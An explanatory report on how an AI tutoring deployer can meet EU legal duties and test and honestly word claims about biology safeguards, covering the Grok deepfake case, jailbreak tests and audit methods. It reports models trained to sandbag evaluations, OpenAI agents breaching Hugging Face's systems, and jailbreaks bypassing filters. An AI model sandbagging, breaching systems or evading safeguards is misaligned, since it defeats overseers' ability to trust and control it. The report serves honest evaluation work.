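The AI Act uses "provider" and "deployer" differently from the AI industry. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. The tutoring company builds a system on another company's model and sells it under its own brand, so the Act would treat it as the provider of that system. The company that holds the weights is the provider of the underlying general-purpose model, and the school is the deployer.

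The tutoring company would therefore have to meet the safeguards test for its anatomy tool even though it can't change the model. Moving abroad wouldn't exempt it, because the law applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The school's duty under the ban is much narrower, because it breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the banned material. A school employee who deliberately gets around an image tool's safeguards to make a nude image breaks the ban, but a teacher who uses a poorly protected tool for an ordinary lesson doesn't, even if the tool produces such an image by accident. A pupil acting privately at home isn't a deployer under the Act, although criminal law may still apply.

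A school could become a provider by commissioning its own AI tutor and running it under the school's name. The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, which carry stricter duties. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Systems that evaluate pupils' learning are on the high-risk list, so a school that turned a general chatbot into an examiner could take on a provider's duties.

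Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list. The amended Act will then require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. If the tutor marked pupils' work and counted as high-risk, the tutoring company could use this rule to ask how its supplier had filtered the training data. But the rule doesn't explicitly require the supplier to hand over the weights or make a version without virology.

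When a deployer takes over as provider, the original provider has a similar duty to disclose known limitations and failure modes and to give targeted access for testing. It could avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

For hazardous biology, the Act puts the main burden on the companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They must test their models, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. They don't have to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights either, and can rely on classifiers if those reduce the risk enough.

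#### Enforcement so far

According to the European Commission, a company that breaks the ban on sexual deepfakes can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The EU's AI Office has exclusive power over most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, while the tutoring company would normally answer to a national authority.

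On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. Those sites are built to make the banned images, so they should be easy cases. Regulators have not yet published a decision that shows how they will judge a general-purpose tool with imperfect filters.

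### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and tell Grok to undress them. Euronews (2026) reports that Grok generated millions of sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

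X first responded by warning users in early January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In mid-January, X said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including paying ones.

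BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on 'Nudification' Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026) relays a Politico report that the block didn't apply to users of Grok's built-in assistant. Reuters then had nine of its reporters upload photographs of themselves and one another and ask for sexualised versions, often telling Grok that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second later in January. The samples were small, but a working safeguard would not fail on most plain requests.

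X's announcement may have been accurate about the one account it named, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Grok no longer undressed people. The tutoring company could make the same mistake if it tested the filter on its website and forgot to test it on its mobile app.

Paul, Weiss lists investigations by the European Commission, the UK's media regulator Ofcom, and the UK and Irish data protection authorities. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October. The Commission had not yet decided its case when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

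The Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X's service or closely enough related to it.

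Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users. Some of the article's other accusations, including that xAI left out industry-standard guardrails, come from lawsuits and have yet to be tested in court. The article is an opinion piece that summarises an unpublished study.

xAI held Grok's weights, so it could use every measure on the EU's list, including cleaning the training data. Access to the weights gives a company more ways to prevent harm, but it still has to use them. A deployer with a well-tested filter on a well-protected model could be in a better legal position than xAI was.

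According to BABL AI, members of the European Parliament called for the new ban in January because of the images on X, and Euronews reports that lawmakers reached a deal on 7 May. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* explains that the older Digital Services Act can cover an AI tool built into a large platform but may not cover a separate nudification app.

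### Erasing personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have a company erase their personal data. If a pupil's name and address are in the tutoring company's document store or saved conversations, the company can find and delete them. Erasure is harder when a hosted model learned personal data during training and can repeat it.

Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg authority argued that a large language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights record only relationships between fragments of words. On that view, a person can demand changes to a system's inputs and outputs but not erasure from the weights, so a good output filter would meet nearly all of what the person can demand.

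The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a more cautious position in December 2024, saying that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model qualifies only if the chance of extracting personal data from its training set is insignificant, whether an attacker works on the model directly or queries it. A filter can lower the risk from queries, but it doesn't prevent direct extraction by someone who has obtained the weights.

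The same opinion lists output filters among the measures that can help a company justify its use of personal data. It also says that an authority could order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the training data or even the model. So the EDPB treats filters as useful evidence of care, but does not say that they satisfy a request for erasure.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has addressed the choice between filters and retraining most directly. It says that when a model contains personal data, the company should consider retraining it without the data, unless that would be disproportionate. In that case, the company can use other measures, including output filters that it has shown to be effective and robust. A filter is therefore the fallback for a model that is too expensive to retrain, which describes nearly every large hosted model.

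The CNIL also favors general rules against revealing personal data over a blacklist of people who have asked for erasure. A blacklist requires the company to keep those people's names, and it can also block too much. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could filter replies about the person, but couldn't block the wrong date without also blocking everything else about them.

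Regulators' more recent work is mostly about what goes into models and what comes out of them. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, describes draft EDPB guidelines with six steps for collecting less personal data, such as using synthetic data and avoiding websites for minors. The consultation closed on 30 October 2026. Collecting less data should mean fewer erasure requests later, but it doesn't help people whose data a model has already learned.

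Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports a joint statement by 61 privacy authorities concerned about AI outputs. They addressed organisations that develop or use AI image and video generators, so a company can't assume that privacy is only the model provider's concern. The tutoring company should delete the data it holds itself and pass other requests to its provider. If it has only filtered a child's name, it shouldn't tell a parent that it has "erased" the child's data, because it can't know whether the data remains in the weights.

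### Copyright and text stored in the weights

Copyright law treats a copy in the model and a copy in a reply as separate issues. In November 2025, two courts ruled within a week of each other and reached opposite conclusions about copies in the model.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced closely in response to simple prompts. The court held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both this memorisation and the text in ChatGPT's replies were reproductions under copyright law. It also held OpenAI responsible for the replies, not the users who typed the prompts. On that reasoning, an output filter would stop the infringing replies but leave the infringing copy in the weights.

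The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the model's outputs before the High Court ruled, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The court held that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights didn't store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so the ruling didn't require Stability to remove anything from the weights.

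The two cases differed in both facts and law. GEMA could show a model reproducing particular lyrics almost word for word, while the London case concerned an image model and a British rule about importing infringing copies. Both were first-instance judgments. The Munich ruling was not final when the court issued it, and the London judge later allowed Getty to appeal.

An American court has also accepted filters as a response to a complaint about outputs. Music publishers sued Anthropic because Claude reproduced song lyrics. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep its guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply them to new models. The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic could train on the lyrics, and the case continued.

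In a separate case brought by book authors, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block infringing text, and the authors didn't allege that any had reached users. Alsup said the case would be different if it had. Ahmed and colleagues later extracted nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though they needed a jailbreak, so a future claimant might have evidence that the book authors didn't present.

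A deployer's immediate risk comes from the text it shows to users. If the tutor displays a long passage from a modern novel, the publisher could try to sue the tutoring company as well as the model's provider. A filter directly addresses that risk. If the courts follow the Munich ruling and treat the weights as a copy, a claim over the weights would naturally be against whoever made or holds them. The tutoring company could still suffer if a court ordered the provider to withdraw the model.

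### Overstating what a product can prevent

Consumer protection law lets the tutoring company use filters instead of removing a capability, as long as it doesn't mislead people about what it has done. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. It also considers the overall impression an advertisement gives. If school districts reasonably take "our tutor cannot help with hazardous biology" to mean that the knowledge is gone from the model, the company may need a reasonable basis for that claim.

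The closest case to the tutoring company's is that of Evolv Technologies, which sold schools scanners that it said used AI to find weapons while ignoring harmless items. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and had set off alarms for laptops and water bottles. The settlement required Evolv to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The FTC only needed to argue that Evolv had promised more than the scanners could do, not that they were useless.

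Exact numbers can mislead too. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent testing on general text put its accuracy at 53%. In August 2025, the FTC issued a final order requiring Workado to have reliable evidence for such claims. A tutoring company could get into similar trouble if it tested its filter on textbook questions and advertised the result as protection against determined attackers.

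Texas has brought a similar case about errors made by a language model. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000. In September 2024 the state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them. A bypass rate needs the same explanation, because it depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried.

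These cases ended in settlements or agreed orders, so no court ruled on how much evidence an AI company needs. None involved a company that claimed to have removed a capability it had only suppressed. But the legal principle is old and doesn't depend on the technology, so regulators could apply it to that claim without a new law.

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading statements and omissions by businesses that sell to consumers. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, describes the directive as a general safety net that covers practices before, during and after a sale and includes vulnerable consumers such as children. The directive applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. Authorities can require a business to produce evidence for its factual claims.

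The directive would protect a parent who buys a subscription to the tutor. A school district isn't a consumer, so it would have to rely on its contract or on national rules about misleading advertising to organisations. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive, but the Parliament and the EU's member governments have not yet agreed on it.

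## How a deployer can test and word a claim

Neither the tutoring company nor the school district can inspect the model behind the company's biology tutor. So the company has to base any promise about hazardous biology on tests of how the tutor behaves, and say honestly what those tests covered.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to get hazardous biology out of the tutor, and all of them fail. The bypass rate could still be above zero. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

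(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer. After n attempts without a success, the bound is about 3/n.

At a 0.3% success rate, about 300 of every 100,000 similar attempts would succeed. The true number may be far lower, but this test can't rule out 300. Lowering the bound to one success in 100,000 would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes. A single success among the 1,000 attempts would raise the bound only to 0.47%, so the company has little to gain by hiding one.

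The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the testers tried 20 jailbreaks on 50 questions each, and each jailbreak either worked on every question or on none, they effectively ran 20 tests, and the bound is about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every success. FAR.AI's automatic grader missed a third of the successful biology attacks, and a grader with that miss rate would raise the bound from 0.3% to 0.45%.

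An adaptive attacker is outside the bound altogether, because the bound applies only to attempts like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it snows. If a weakness affects a share ε of test questions, a tester who picks questions at random needs about

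ln(1/η) / ε

of them to find it with probability 1 − η. For a weakness that affects one question in a million, a 95% chance of finding it takes about three million questions. A pupil who has read about the weakness online needs one.

The company should therefore let its testers adapt too, but it can't then report their success rate as the tutor's bypass rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that testers who hunt for hard cases learn nothing reliable about the average case. Stopping when the results look good also invalidates the usual statistics.

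Their alternative works like a series of bets. Suppose the company claims that the tutor answers correctly at least 90% of the time on every sizeable group of questions. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the tutor does worse on some group, say 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. If the company's claim is true, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however the tester chooses the next group or decides when to stop. If the tutor's first three answers are wrong, the stake reaches 27, which is enough to reject the claim.

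A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass can certify a system as robust only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. Having four people try a list of known jailbreaks doesn't meet that condition.

### Putting a price on a failed search

Timm and colleagues convert a failed search into dollars. They imagine an attacker who picks attacks from a pool in random order, tests each in stages as FAR.AI did, and stops at the first universal jailbreak. Apart from a correction for attacks that are nearly the same, the cost is roughly

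price per attempt × attempts per attack × number of attacks tried before one works.

If no attack in the pool worked, the number an attacker would need to try could be infinite, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three to get a minimum. With no successes among 1,000 attacks, as many as 3 in 1,000 might work, and an attacker would then try about 333 on average to find one that does. They put the cost of this at more than $14,200. They give the same figure for every model and subject in which they found no universal jailbreak, so it can't be used to rank them.

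The figure is better understood as a lower bound on the average amount an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend, at 95% confidence, but if 3 attacks in 1,000 worked, about one attacker in ten would find a working attack for under $1,500. Like FAR.AI's other cost estimates, the figure applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's software and its fixed attacks.

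The same reasoning applies to time. If four testers spend 40 hours each without a success, the rule of three supports a claim that breaking the tutor takes at least 160/3, or about 53, hours on average, not that it takes more than 160. Even the lower figure holds only if the chance of success is the same in every hour. Testers usually improve with practice, and this test provides no evidence about what a tester could do after 40 hours.

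### What an auditor can learn through an API

An outside auditor makes a result more believable, but an auditor hired by the tutoring company has the same limited access to the model as the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. Even the lowest, which relies mostly on a few weeks of API access, includes several versions of the model, its written reasoning, its token scores and the ability to switch off safety classifiers. The tutoring company's auditor would usually need the provider's agreement to get these.

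An audit at the lowest level can find basic failures in the safeguards and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out. It can miss abilities that take skill to bring out, and anything the audited company hides. Brundage and colleagues give a suitably modest sample conclusion, which states the length of the audit and the type of access, then reports that the auditors "found no evidence" of the ability.

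Questioning a model gives especially weak evidence that it lacks an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose in certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Methods that relied on questioning alone failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. This was a deliberate worst case, but an auditor who sees only a model's replies can't rule it out with certainty.

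*UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the access that good evaluations need: a version of the model trained only to be helpful, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and a fine-tuning API.

More queries can sometimes make up for less access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each one received. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals when the task was to measure whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but internal access was decisive for detecting that a developer had swapped in a reply to a different question. They didn't test for hazardous knowledge. But a refusal rate is an average, like their measure of fairness, so extra queries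 probably help more with measuring refusals than with establishing that the model lacks an ability.

Any report of the audit should state the terms of access. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers over six days. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. Readers told only that outsiders had investigated would probably imagine something more thorough.

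The auditor also has to test the tutor that pupils use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that researchers couldn't reproduce the behaviour of finished chatbots using the controls available through an API. The tutoring company's prompts, document search and filters could likewise make the tutor's results differ from those of the model tested through an API.

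### When the model changes after the test

A test result applies to the system tested, and a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. A company that tested on the first of each month could have missed the change.

A dated model name is not a reliable guarantee either. OpenAI's older API attaches a code to each reply that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months by repeatedly sending the same request to six model names. The most consistent name, a dated version of GPT-4o, returned 37 different codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. A new code may reflect only different hardware, so a deployer can't use the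 codes to show whether a model's behaviour changed. OpenAI has since marked the code as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't return one.

A deployer can check whether a service is running a different model by asking questions at the edge of the expected model's knowledge, since models differ in which questions they answer correctly and which wrong answers they repeat. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this method to catch all 155 substitutions they tested, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. Of the 28 services they checked on six platforms, 7 gave answers that didn't fit the advertised model. A check costs about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra.

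Partial substitution, where only some requests go to another model, is harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) evaluated an earlier test and found that it did no better than chance when 20% of requests went elsewhere. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports detecting a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with 200 requests costing less than 16 cents. Some methods, such as the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), need a trusted copy of the model to compare against, which the tutoring company can't get for a closed model.

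These methods look for a different model and could easily miss a retrained filter. The company can check for a retrained filter by comparing the tutor's behaviour with its past behaviour. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes a way to detect a change from a baseline without identifying the model. For the tutor, the company could take 100 attacks that it used to refuse and 100 harmless questions that it used to answer, and repeat them every day. If the bypass rate for attacks like these rose to 3%, the daily check would have a 95% chance of catching at least one success, but if it rose only to 0.3%, the chance would be 26%.

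A provider could offer stronger proof through cryptographic attestation, in which secure hardware signs a record of the exact weights and settings that produced each reply. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this expensive at commercial scale, and a deployer can't do it without the provider.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list their assumptions and lapse automatically when any assumption stops being true. AISI's reasons to test again include major model updates, new tools such as web search, and newly discovered ways around safeguards. The tutoring company can monitor its own tools and prompts closely, but it depends on the provider's announcements and its own daily checks to learn about other changes.

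### Building a safety case

A safety case connects test results to the claim they are meant to support. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, which is an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability, from a control case, which is an argument that safeguards keep the risk low even though the model has that ability. If the tutoring company used a leading hosted model, it could make only a control case about hazardous biology.

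AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) sets out five steps for a company: stating what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, listing the safeguards, gathering evidence that they work, planning regular retests, and deciding whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI also recommends using outside testers or reviewers and publishing the justification, with redactions if necessary.

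*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could turn attack tests into an estimate of harm. Testers record how long it takes to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards. Suppose a novice using an unprotected model would have a 5% chance of causing serious harm after 60 days of work, and getting the same answers despite the safeguards would take another 40 days. The novice would then need 100 days to reach a 5% chance, and fewer people would persist that long. The developer combines this delay with estimates of how many people try, how long they persist and how much damage a success would do.

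The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example keeps testing after launch and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk approaches a set limit. In their simulation, which used made-up inputs, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a month was fast enough. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

The tutoring company can use only part of this argument. It has no unprotected version of the model to test, so it would need the provider's figures. Clymer and colleagues also say the case is difficult to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and a district may worry about a pupil getting a single dangerous answer. The company can still promise a quick response, because it could move every account to the fixed-reply quiz within hours of discovering a working jailbreak, without waiting for the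 provider to fix it.

### Four claims and their wording

The tutoring company could make claims of four different strengths. The figures in the examples below are invented.

The firmest claim concerns tools and documents that the company never connected:

> "The tutor has no function that changes grades and no access to other pupils' marks. This applies to version 4.2, and we will tell schools before it changes."

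The evidence is a full list of the tutor's tools, documents and credentials, together with attempts to reach the gradebook by every available route. A security firm can check all of this without the provider's help.

A claim about ordinary use covers pupils who ask directly and don't try to disguise the request:

> "We set the tutor to decline requests for help with making pathogens more dangerous. On 1 December 2026 it declined 994 of 1,000 such requests written in plain language. It also wrongly declined 31 of 1,000 normal biology questions. This test did not include attempts to trick the tutor."

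The test questions should resemble what pupils type, and the people who built the filter shouldn't grade the replies. If six of 1,000 replies fail, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.2%.

A claim about resistance to attack has to describe the attackers:

> "In November 2026, four professional testers from an outside firm spent 160 hours trying to get the tutor to answer 20 questions about hazardous biology. We paid the firm $25,000. The testers used pupil accounts and changed their methods as they went. They got no usable answers. Someone with more time, other methods or direct access to the model might succeed."

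This wording omits a bypass rate because the testers adapted their attacks. This search cost $25,000, but the company shouldn't present that figure as the price of breaking the tutor.

A claim that the model lacks the capability needs evidence from inside the provider:

> "The provider left advanced virology out of this model's training data. An independent laboratory tested the model with its safeguards off, and again after trying to recover the subject by fine-tuning. It found no sign that the model had learned advanced virology. The model may still be able to use material that a pupil pastes in."

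The tutoring company couldn't honestly say this about a leading model whose provider treats it as highly capable in biology. It might be able to say it about a much weaker model, or about one whose provider had filtered the training data and allowed the tests.

*Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that audit reports cover the auditors' expertise, pay and conflicts of interest, their access and resources, and the conditions that would make the results obsolete. For the tutor, the main points would be:

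| Claim | Who can supply the evidence | When it expires | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such tool or document | The company, checked by a security firm | When anyone adds a tool, document, credential or permission | Other copies or routes, and what the model may know anyway |
| Declines in ordinary use | The company, preferably with outside graders | When the model, prompt or any filter changes, or after a set period such as three months | The questions, the date, and both kinds of error |
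| Withstood a stated test | Independent testers | On the same changes, or when a relevant new jailbreak appears | Who tested, their pay, access, time and methods, and every success |
| Model lacks the capability | The provider, or an auditor with its cooperation | When the model changes or someone finds a better way to bring the ability out | What was left out of training, how testers tried to recover it, and what a prompt can put back |

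The three-month limit is a judgement, and a company whose provider updates its filters often should choose a shorter one.

### Why "cannot" and "removed" usually mislead

Testing a sample of prompts can't establish that a tutor "cannot" do something, because the word covers everything anyone might type. "Cannot" is accurate for a gradebook function that doesn't exist, but not for knowledge the model probably still has. A school that believes the claim may stop supervising pupils or dismiss a report that the tutor gave a dangerous answer.

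"Removed" suggests somebody changed the model. A company that has added a filter can say it "blocks" or "declines" such requests, as long as it also says how often the filter fails. It can say it "removed" a textbook chapter it deleted from the tutor's library, but not that it removed the chapter's subject.

A parent could fairly object that this careful wording doesn't answer their question, which is whether the tutor is safe. Few parents will read about upper bounds, and some will take "none of 1,000 attempts succeeded" to mean that none ever will, so precise figures can also mislead.

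The company could first tell parents, "The tutor refuses to help with dangerous biology, but a determined person may be able to get round this", and link to the full evidence for the district to read. This short statement gives parents a reason to supervise and report problems, which a claim that the tutor "cannot" help would not.

If the company words its claim honestly, it may still lose sales to a competitor that promises more. A district can reduce that disadvantage by asking every seller for the same information: the date of the last test, who ran it, what they were allowed to try, how often they succeeded, and what has changed since. A seller that says its product "cannot" do something would then have to show its evidence too.
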